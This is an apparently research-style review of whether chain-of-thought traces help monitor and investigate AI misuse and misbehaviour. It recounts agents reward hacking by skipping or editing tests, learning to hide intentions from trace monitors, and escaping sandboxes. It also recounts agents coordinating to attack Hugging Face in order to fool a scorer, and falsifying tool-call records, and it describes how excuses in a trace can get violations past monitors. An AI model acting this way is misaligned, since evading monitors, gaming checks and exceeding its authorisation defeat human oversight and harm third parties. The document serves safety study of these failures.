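Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on a harder problem, in which a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests. Asking one of the monitors to reason step by step raised its AUC slightly, from 0.945 to 0.958. AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

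### Do deployed safeguards read the trace?

A provider could have a good trace monitor but not use it to screen customers. Davies and Bearman audited disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to October 2026 and found that all three publish scores for monitors with and without access to the trace. Most of those tests concern agents that misbehave on their own. The audit did not examine whether monitors cover all the relevant traffic, so it does not show whether the safeguards against misuse read the trace at all.

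A published score is therefore poor evidence that anyone is reading customers' traces. OpenAI has said that its trace monitor would probably have caught the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face if the monitor had been running. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers disclose any important differences between the monitor they tested and the one in production. For misuse, it would also help if developers disclosed which products the monitor covers and whether it reads the raw trace.

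### When the purpose is ambiguous

Much security work is dual-use, meaning that the same program can serve an honest or a criminal purpose. A tool that collects saved passwords could help an administrator find weak ones or help a thief. Prompt checks struggle most with these cases, and the model's own reading of the request might help.

As with the supposed backup tool, the trace records the purpose the user claimed, which may not be the real one. But it can still show that the story doesn't fit the work. An administrator normally controls the security software on his employer's computers, so a plan to avoid that software would be odd. A provider could also compare the purposes that one account has claimed over time, and look more closely at someone who claims to be an administrator today but claimed to be a student last week. Those claims are in the prompts too, so for this comparison the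 trace is mostly a convenient restatement. These checks will catch careless liars, but they can miss someone who keeps his story consistent and asks for nothing that contradicts it.

A monitor that uses the trace this way must also tell similar sentences apart. Kakkar and colleagues distinguish a model that examines what the user might intend from one that supplies a benign motive to justify helping. Both kinds of sentence discuss intent, but only the second moves the model towards compliance. When they asked monitors to sort sentences into all 16 of their labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best existing model, had an average F1 of 0.56, and a specially trained small model reached 0.64. Probes that only had to separate harmful sentences from safe ones scored from 0.70 to more than 0.85.

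ReasoningShield's middle category is a more practical response to ambiguity. A provider could block traces containing instructions someone could act on, but only log those that discuss a method in general terms. It could also apply stricter rules to new accounts than to verified security companies. That would block fewer honest professionals, although their traces will still contain a lot of material about theft and evasion.

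### Jobs split into pieces

A user can also hide a purpose by never stating it. The man could ask on Monday for code that finds a certain kind of file, on Tuesday for code that sends a file to a server, and on Wednesday for a way to run a program in the background. Each trace would contain only one part of the job and an ordinary explanation for it.

Pramod and colleagues tested how well monitors handle this within a single conversation. They used 582 harmful tasks that earlier researchers had divided into three to thirteen requests, along with 583 harmless ones. A Gemma 4 model played the agent and made up the results of its tool calls. Monitors scored the conversation as it unfolded.

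The researchers also checked whether the first flag came on time, between the point where the agent first committed to a harmful action and the step that completed the job. In one conversation, at message 25 the agent committed to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it mailed the stolen data to the attacker, so a first flag between those messages counted as on time. The table gives results for a Gemma 4 monitor that could flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

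| What the monitor judged | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag on time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, seen alone | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of all the requests together, with the whole conversation so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, with the whole conversation so far | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that a first model had picked out of the conversation | 93% | 50% |

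The monitors that used the whole conversation caught most of what the single-message monitor missed. Monitors were much worse at timing than at detection, mainly because they flagged preparatory steps before anything harmful had happened. The timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same conversations they used for scoring. Choosing them on separate data lowered the figures by about 12 percentage points on average.

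When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations on most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because no harm followed, but a provider looking for people who repeatedly attempt misuse might want them.

The comparison varied how much of the conversation a monitor saw. The agent's messages usually included some reasoning, but we can't tell from this comparison how much that reasoning contributed. Each job also stayed within one conversation, so the results may not hold for the man who spreads his requests over three days.

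If the man uses one account, the provider could review his sessions together. Traces might make this easier, because in them models restate requests and describe what the code is for, but this is untested. Giving a monitor more history may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite a study of a misbehaving agent that spread a hidden task over several code submissions, where only a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught it. If he instead uses several accounts or several companies' models, no single provider has all the pieces, and reading each trace more carefully won't supply the missing ones. Even a fully faithful trace cannot describe a plan that the model never received, so this objection is the stronger of the two.

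### What the trace would have to improve

Flagging up to 10% of harmless conversations may be acceptable in a test, but real misuse is rare. The share of flags that are correct is the monitor's precision:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here r is recall, f is the false positive rate and p is the share of sessions that are harmful. The table shows the effect of lowering the false positive rate in the earlier example, which has a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor with 90% recall.

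| False positive rate | Real cases flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Raising recall to 100% at the 1% false positive rate would increase precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Reducing false positives would help the people who review the flags far more.

Existing trace classifiers are far from these rates. At the error rates that Wu and colleagues measured, YuFeng-XGuard-8B would flag about 86 of the 100 harmful sessions and nearly 158,000 harmless ones, or about 1,800 flags for each harmful session it caught. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than their test set, in which some of the safe traces were responses to harmful prompts. But the classifier's false positive rate would still have to be about 158 times lower on ordinary traffic than in that test to reach 0.1%.

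Suppose checks on prompts and outputs already catch 90 of the 100 cases, and the provider adds a trace monitor to every session. If the monitor catches five of the remaining ten but has a 1% false positive rate, it could add almost 10,000 false alarms, or about 2,000 for each extra case caught. That might be worthwhile for a catastrophic harm, but hardly for most misuse.

The trace looks more promising as a second check on sessions that something else has flagged. In the first row of the table, a reader who used the trace to clear nine out of ten false alarms, without losing any real cases, would cut the review queue from about 10,100 sessions to about 1,100. But the trace can make a good cover story sound reasonable, so the reader may also clear a user who deceived the model. A provider could measure this by having reviewers judge the same flagged sessions with and without the trace, then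 comparing how often they clear misuse and how often they mistake honest work for misuse. The sessions would include plenty of honest security work and some successful deceptions.

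## What have tests and live use of chain-of-thought monitors found?

Most evidence on how trace monitors perform comes from models that cheated on tasks, exceeded their instructions or escaped from test environments. In a study from March 2025, a monitor missed far fewer cases when it could read the trace, but in a test made public in November 2026, a newer monitor missed far more.

### OpenAI's reward-hacking study

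Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored to earn the score without doing the task. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for it while OpenAI was training its then most advanced model, a relative of o1 and o3-mini. The model worked as an agent on coding tasks that required adding a feature to existing software, and it earned its reward if all the unit tests passed.

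During training, the agent discovered two cheats that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped the tests. Both left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could find them with a text search and use the results as an answer key.

The monitor was GPT-4o with short instructions to look for signs that the agent was gaming or skipping the tests. One version received only the agent's tool calls and final outputs, and the other also received the agent's chain of thought.

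| Measure | Actions only | Actions and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Recall, skipping the tests | 80% | 97% |
| Recall, both cheats | 60% | 95% |
| Precision, both cheats | 81% | 77% |

Adding the trace cut the share of missed cheats from 40% to 5%. Precision fell slightly, but this is harder to interpret because the monitor checked for any kind of cheating while the answer key covered only two kinds, so a correct flag for another kind counted as a false alarm.

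The trace helped because the agent's reasoning in it was very explicit. In one run, the agent wrote that the tests checked only one function, that a real solution would be hard, and that it could "fudge" the result. It then made the function always report success.

The monitor also caught cheats that worked on only one or a few tasks. The agent wrote placeholder code where the tests checked little, altered software libraries that the tests relied on, and recovered the official solution from files left behind by mistake. No one had a complete list of these cheats, so nobody knows how many the monitor missed. Baker and colleagues came across few that it failed to flag, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

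GPT-4o was a much weaker programmer than the agent it was monitoring, and even GPT-4o-mini caught some of the cheating. This is encouraging for anyone who expects to supervise models with less capable monitors. OpenAI gives the example of a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code. The bug would be very hard to find by reading the code, but easy to suspect if the agent had written that it meant to cheat. This advantage disappears if the agent stops writing down its intentions.

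The monitor had only a small advantage over people in finding the common cheats. The researchers noticed the early exit at about the same time as the monitor did. The monitor found the skipped tests first, but the researchers thought they would soon have noticed those too. The monitor was probably more useful for finding unusual cases, which a person checking a small sample could easily miss.

### Penalising bad thoughts

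A developer whose monitor can recognise plans to cheat might be tempted to punish such plans during training. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model. They told the agent not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test as submitted but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. The monitor in this experiment read only the trace.

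Without a penalty for cheating, the agent cheated more as training went on and described the cheating more explicitly in its traces. By halfway through training, the monitor caught nearly all of it. The researchers then changed the reward so that the agent had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. The agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than before, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor missed nearly all of it.

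In a typical run, the penalised agent wrote in its trace about several plausible causes of a fault and which files to check. It then changed a test so that it would pass regardless of what the software did, but the trace no longer contained anything for the monitor to flag.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such simple cheats worked only because their monitor did not see the model's actions. A monitor that did would have had a good chance of catching them. The researchers also expect complex cheats to be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning. That protection should weaken as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

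They also tested a gentler use of the monitor, rejecting finished solutions and letting the agent try again, up to 32 times. Midway through training, the agent that had never faced a penalty often used up all 32 attempts without getting a solution accepted, which shows that the monitor still worked. The penalised agent could always get something accepted. For roughly the first quarter of training, it produced more genuine solutions than the other agent and cheated no more often. After that, the share of its accepted solutions that were cheats rose quickly, while the other agent's stayed low.

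A little pressure on the trace therefore improved the agent, but more pressure taught it to hide its intentions. The researchers could tell the difference because they had an independent way to detect cheating. Most real training has no such check, so a developer would see fewer alarms whether the agent had improved or had learned to hide its intentions. The paper therefore recommends not putting pressure on the trace and accepting a "monitorability tax", meaning a somewhat less capable or more expensive model whose reasoning people can still monitor.

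Training can also put indirect pressure on the trace. If developers fix only the flaws they find with a trace monitor, cheats that leave no sign in the trace survive and earn rewards. OpenAI had used its monitor in this way, although it had found no evidence of harm. Penalties for long reasoning might make models rely more on latent reasoning. Because the same network writes both the trace and the answer, training answers to comply with usage policies may also change the trace.

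OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that they had accidentally applied direct pressure by grading traces in some of their training. A developer can't tell whether such grading affected the traces by checking that they still look normal, because this kind of pressure produces innocent-looking traces. It needs cases where it already knows what the model did, such as the altered tests in the 2025 experiment.

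### Broader tests and a decline

The earlier 2025 study covered only agents that cheat on unit tests. In December 2025 OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, with 13 evaluations across 24 environments. It again found that reading a model's reasoning was far more effective than reading its outputs alone, so the earlier result was not limited to that kind of cheating.

Later models have been harder to monitor. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. The card reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A model that writes less gives a monitor less text to examine, but at most lengths Astra was harder to monitor even when the two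 models wrote similar amounts, so shorter traces can't be the whole explanation.

A monitor can fail whether or not the model is trying to hide something. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the two cases separately, as monitorability under "non-adversarial" and "adversarial" conditions. On the adversarial case, the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring "in some tests". The blogger finds this alarming, but accepts that monitors with access to both the chain of thought and the model's actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

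The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, has reached a similar view from its own work. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### When the trace made a monitor worse

In an AISI simulation, a monitor did worse with the trace than without it, whereas the results above suggest only that the trace has become less useful. GPT-6 Astra committed violations in a simulated security exercise, and GPT-6.2 Astra had to find them. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), the monitor missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also received the full trace.

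| Test | Monitor | Model being monitored | Missed with actions only | Missed with actions and trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | Relative of o1 and o3-mini | 40% | 5% |
| AISI, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 19% | 51% |

The two tests used different tasks, monitors and models, so the table can't show which difference reversed the result. Exame reports that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives no reason for the monitor's worse performance and omits the number of records in the comparison.

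The group with the 51% rate must have had at least 35 records, because no smaller group can give a rate that rounds to 51%. If each condition had 35 records, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap of 32 percentage points, though the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 53 points. This calculation assumes that the records were independent. If most of them came from a few similar scenarios, the result would be much weaker evidence about other situations.

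Exame also reports only the violations that the monitor missed, not how often it flagged innocent records, so its results don't show whether the trace made the monitor worse at telling guilty records from innocent ones or only more cautious about raising an alarm. Suppose the monitor wrongly flagged 40% of innocent records when it saw only the actions, and 2% when it also had the trace. The two versions would then score 0.49 and 0.48 on g-mean², which combines recall and the false positive rate, and the trace would only have made the monitor more cautious. If the false positive rate barely changed, the trace made the monitor much worse at telling the records apart.

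One possible cause is that the trace persuaded the monitor. An agent that is about to do something forbidden may write a reason why it is acceptable, for example that the restriction doesn't apply to this step. Unlike a monitor that sees only the actions, one that also sees the trace reads this justification. Exame raises the possibility that a convincing explanation can let a violation through. The agent in the 2025 study had mostly written confessions, which would explain why the trace helped there.

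AISI also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. This could raise the number of misses, but it doesn't by itself explain why the monitor missed more with the trace, because the monitor belonged to the same family in both conditions. If GPT-6.2 Astra didn't regard some action as a violation, it should have missed that action with or without the trace. A shared blind spot explains the increase only if it affects how the monitor judges reasoning, and the two explanations would then be parts of the same problem. The monitor might, for instance, accept an excuse because it would have produced the same one.

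Another possibility is that the monitor missed a brief violation among pages of ordinary planning, since a full trace can be very long.

Further tests could separate these explanations. If persuasion is the cause, removing the sentences where the agent justifies itself should restore most of the monitor's recall. Replacing them with neutral text of the same length would show whether length matters. Using a monitor from another company would test for shared blind spots, although OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full traces only with OpenAI's own models.

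The result undermines the assumption that extra information can only help a monitor, but it doesn't overturn the earlier results. Exame also mentions tests presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in which traces helped monitors find problems that the actions alone had not revealed.

A developer could run both versions and investigate anything that either one flags. In the 2025 study this would have added very little, because the action-only monitor caught almost nothing that the other missed. In the AISI simulation, running both would have raised recall from 49% to at least 81%, if both versions judged the same records. Running both would also produce a second set of false alarms.

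### OpenAI's layered monitoring

Models may also recognise simulations, a problem that live use mostly avoids. Exame describes a November 2026 study in which OpenAI counted how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A model that suspects a test may behave differently or write a more careful trace, so a monitor's test score may not predict how well the monitor works elsewhere.

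OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, is the fullest public account of live monitoring. It describes a system that OpenAI runs mainly on its own training, evaluations and internal use. The system has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by human responders. The first layers use little enough computing power to run on a great deal of activity, and the later ones use more on fewer cases.

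Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI has set to catch as much as possible, even if that means false alarms. The company doesn't yet know how well the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the system. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the most advanced reinforcement learning runs and all internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go directly to the next layer.

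Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, trace and tool calls, with the context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. For the advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more text. A turn can last a long time, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

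If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over at layer 2. It can read the monitored agent's full history, check what an evaluation was supposed to involve, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. Security investigators look for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as an escape from a sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain the agent), while alignment investigators look for behaviour researchers would want to study.

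Layer 3 applies to sensitive work. An automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other technical records to determine whether to alert a person. The most urgent alerts go to the security and training teams. Diario TI reports that OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

The AISI result is directly relevant to this design because OpenAI's layer 1 reviewer sees the trace and the actions together, as AISI's monitor did when it missed half the violations. Later layers examine only what the reviewer has flagged, so if it accepts an agent's excuse, the investigator and the network logs may never be used. But the reviewer has several chances to catch an agent during a long run. An agent that gets past one check with an excuse must also get past the next, and its actions may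 become harder to excuse.

The random sample also works best on long runs. If OpenAI selects each piece of activity independently, an agent that the probes never flag has a 5% chance of review on any one piece. Over 50 pieces, the chance of at least one review rises to 92%, though the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem.

### The replay and the September alert

OpenAI has published two results for the expanded system, both of them the company's own figures. In the first test, OpenAI ran the recorded activity from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face through the new system. The Indian magazine Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident.

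Thirty hours is plenty of time to stop a training or evaluation run. But the replay used an incident that OpenAI had already studied and that had prompted the improvements, so detecting it was much easier than catching something new. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The replay also doesn't show how many false alarms responders would have handled that week, which affects how quickly they would have acted on the real one.

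The second result comes from live use. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. It did so by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The monitoring system flagged the model's activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened containment.

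This is better evidence than the replay because the system caught the model when nobody knew the outcome in advance. But it is a single success that the company chose to report, and such an account would omit any escapes the monitors missed unless they were found some other way. OpenAI's post lists red-teaming, in which testers attack the system on purpose, and audits of internal traffic, which could both find some of those escapes.

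Neither result isolates the contribution of the trace. The system also uses activations, tool calls and, for sensitive work, network logs, and an escape to the internet tends to leave signs in several of these. Ordinary security tools can catch some of these cases. In one of AISI's own evaluations, a model was given a cyber task that was accidentally impossible. It ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. To measure what the trace adds in live use, OpenAI could rerun its replay without the trace and report how much later the alert came, if it came at all.

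### Do the results carry over to misuse?

These findings apply best to misuse when the user is open about what he wants. A monitor that can recognise a plan to skip the tests should also be able to recognise a plan to secretly copy other people's passwords. A weak model should also still be able to monitor a stronger one, because understanding a stated purpose takes less skill than working out what a complicated program does. However, an open request is also visible in the prompt, so the chain of thought adds less than it did when an agent came up with the cheat on its own.

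The AISI result is the more worrying precedent when the user is deceptive. If a persuasive rationale caused the extra misses, the problem could be worse in misuse cases, because the user can supply the rationale. If the man who wants other people's passwords gives a cover story and the trace repeats it, the monitor reads the story twice, the second time from a model that appears to have considered it. Nobody has shown that monitors miss such cases more often when they see the trace, but this possibility is a specific reason to check.

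In the 2025 experiment, the agent learned to hide its intentions because training penalized traces that revealed them. Baker and colleagues point out that a company that wants to show traces to its customers might train the model to keep harmful material out of them. This commercial motive could lead to a similar penalty, and if the training went wrong, the model could learn to leave the harmful purpose out of its trace and help anyway. Showing users a filtered summary instead avoids that commercial pressure, provided investigators can still read the raw trace.

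A model can also become safer against misuse while becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, when working as an agent, handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including requests for help with fraud or planning violent attacks, although its monitorability fell. Better refusals leave less misuse for a monitor to find, but the requests that still get through are likely to be better disguised and may well be harder to detect.

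The monitor's precision would be much lower for misuse, because misuse is far rarer than the two cheats in the 2025 study were. If the cheats appeared in one run in ten, a monitor with 95% recall and 77% precision would have a false positive rate of about 3%. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, only about one in 330 of the same monitor's flags would be correct. Baker and colleagues never intended their monitor to detect misuse, and the real false positive rate could be lower.

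Responses to alerts would also differ between internal and external use. When an alert concerns OpenAI's own training run, the company can pause the run and read everything without disrupting anyone outside. A three-minute response is fast enough if the agent needs another 30 hours to do damage, but a customer may have the finished program within a minute. Pausing a customer's session by mistake also interrupts honest work. The random 5% check is also much weaker for a short conversation than for an agent that runs for days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reflects this difference. It lists close monitoring of behaviour under internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment "at scale" under external deployment. According to Diario TI, the layered system covers part of external use, with adjustments.

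The missing experiment would replace the misbehaving agent in these tests with a malicious person. Testers would give a model the same coding jobs while posing as honest professionals, as people open about a criminal purpose, and as criminals with good cover stories. Monitors from at least two companies, all set to the same low false positive rate on ordinary traffic, would judge each session with and without the raw trace. The cover stories would matter most. If the trace raised recall for open criminals but lowered it for those with cover stories, a provider would do better to show its monitor the actions first and add the trace only after the monitor had recorded a verdict.

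## Do traces help investigators reconstruct what happened?

Unlike monitors, investigators already know that something went wrong, they can spend weeks studying it, and a false lead wastes their time without interrupting anyone's work. Traces are very useful in these conditions, mainly for explaining why something happened. Other records are usually better for showing who did it and what they did. The best evidence comes from a case of misbehaviour in which outside researchers examined the raw traces of more than a thousand agents.

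### Investigations of misuse

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The group, which Anthropic called GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences.

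Anthropic's public account relied on what the hackers asked for, which tools Claude used and how fast the requests came, not on Claude's chain of thought. Its investigators may have read traces internally, but they didn't need them to show that a break-in had happened. They also had reason to distrust what Claude said about its own work, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A trace might have shown whether Claude ever doubted the cover story, and at which step, but that would be more useful for fixing the model than for proving the case.

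Investigators outside the company that runs the model rarely have its traces, but they sometimes find other things the model wrote. In January 2026 the security company Check Point described VoidLink, malware for Linux servers that it concluded an AI model had written almost entirely, probably for a single developer. The developer had accidentally exposed his working files, including planning documents written by the model. The plans contained specifications and scheduled many weeks of work for three teams, but the first working version took less than a week.

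Such a document resembles a trace in that both describe what a model is going to build, but the model wrote the document as an output for someone to follow. Anyone who finds the file can read it, whereas the raw trace normally stays with the provider. The document contains the final plan and usually leaves out rejected options and any reasoning about whether to refuse. Because the model wrote it beforehand, it can also mislead an investigator about what happened. VoidLink's plan, for example, describes three teams that probably never existed.

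### The attack on Hugging Face

Two reports published on 26 August 2026 describe how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote one, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examines the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

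OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible to solve that way. The agents were supposed to be cut off from each other and from the internet, but they shared an internal service for downloading software, and on 8 July they began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually joined the main board. Agents also got onto the internet, where they found exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face and reached the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, so it was misbehaviour, though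 human criminals might have carried out a similar attack.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week after the breach. The connection came from ordinary security evidence and did not require reading a trace. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and the next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

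Hugging Face had published its own analysis on 29 July, with code and evidence from its systems. Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from both companies for some technical details of the break-in, and focused on the agents' reasoning and how they worked together.

### How the researchers worked

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits to run OpenAI's models for the analysis. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or more than 30 working years for the whole set.

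The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people, tampering with records or trying to warn someone. The model picked out relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then examined the highest-rated passages, along with random samples, and wrote reports. The researchers checked what they could by hand.

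The researchers also had to check whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so by looking for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI instead selected transcripts that mentioned the location of the main message board. To test this selection, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for another six. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

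This check is worth copying because outside investigators usually depend on the company they are investigating for their data. It requires a second record to compare with the transcripts, and here OpenAI supplied both. The check still helped, since on their third visit the researchers discovered that agents had falsified some of their tool-call records, which an earlier search for deception on the smaller set had missed.

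### Why the agents attacked

Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. A log of their actions would show that they had the answers and still spent days attacking Hugging Face. The traces explain why. The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags without the attack.

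A mistaken belief like this would be very hard to infer from actions alone. Forlini notes that media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, and that METR and Redwood rejected the idea that the agents were after the answers. To examine motives more closely, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several motives.

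| Reason given in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
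| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two reasons are nearly tied, but when the model had to choose one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were hard to separate. A record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution and might also show how the scorer had judged the attempt.

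OpenAI's report puts more weight on the solutions. It states that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", although it also describes attempts to trick the evaluator. The finding about the scorer seems more convincing, because the agents could already generate flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But two groups with access to the same kind of traces still described the motive differently.

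The message board alone would have revealed part of this, since agents told each other that the scorer was strict. But their compressed shorthand was hard to follow. Many messages contained the word PHASEONE, an agent's name that the researchers first took for a stage of some project. Once the researchers had nearly all the transcripts, they could find out who had written a message, who had read it and what the reader did next.

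The board also held something similar to VoidLink's planning documents. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. Someone who recovered only those notes would have known what the founder had found and what it was working on. The newcomer's trace also shows how it used the notes. For example, the newcomer wrote that the founder had already inspected one piece of code, so there was no need to inspect it again.

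### Awareness and restraint

The traces also show that agents often knew the attack was not part of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. The analysis covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, which is enough to show that such awareness was common but too few to give a reliable rate.

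An investigator can't tell from actions alone whether an agent misunderstood its limits or understood them and carried on anyway. A developer would want to know which, because clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding. These agents mostly understood their limits.

Traces can also record decisions that led to no action. The researchers searched every transcript for agents that considered warning a person. They found between three and six, none of which gave a warning. One of those agents considered reporting exposed credentials but decided that this wasn't its task. Another agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. A third suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for permission. The agent that had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and opened the first way into the company's systems vetoed the idea as social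 engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get access. No email was sent, so an action log would not contain one.

The researchers counted 533 agents on the board at this stage, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. Some of the reasons in their traces were surprisingly generous. Some agents wrote that sharing a discovery would help their peers but not themselves, and a few gave up their own chance of passing to test something for the group. Wijk and colleagues quote one that hesitated because it had a very large budget left, then decided that its prospects were already poor and the sacrifice was rational.

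OpenAI used traces to investigate where this cooperation came from. The company trains models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was not available. It reviewed reasoning and other records from one of the training runs behind the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents had stayed at roughly the same rate during training, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also increased, and training had rewarded some of them. One agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, which the site did not allow. It took full control of the machine to change the time, and received a reward for completing the task.

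These findings concern the reasons agents wrote down, which may not have caused their behaviour. They are still far more specific than anything the researchers could have learned from a list of commands.

### False records and candid traces

Agents can falsify the log of which commands they ran, though such a log normally seems more reliable than a model's description of what it did. In the Hugging Face case, agents had falsified some of the tool-call records in at least 96 of the transcripts (about 7%), so that the transcript showed a false command or result. They were developing ways to convince an imagined scorer that they had obtained their flags properly.

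All the false records the researchers found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command should have returned a certain word, but the transcript records a different one. The agent then wrote in its chain of thought that the fake had worked. The chain of thought was therefore more accurate than the action log, although most people would expect the log to be more accurate.

The agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, and a search of all the transcripts found no evidence that they planned to. One agent considered manipulating the evidence of what it had done, and seemed to assume that its thoughts might not be logged. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents thought this way, but suggest that OpenAI's models may have learned that scorers ignore chains of thought, because OpenAI tries not to train on them. If that is right, it supports Baker and colleagues' advice to avoid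 such training.

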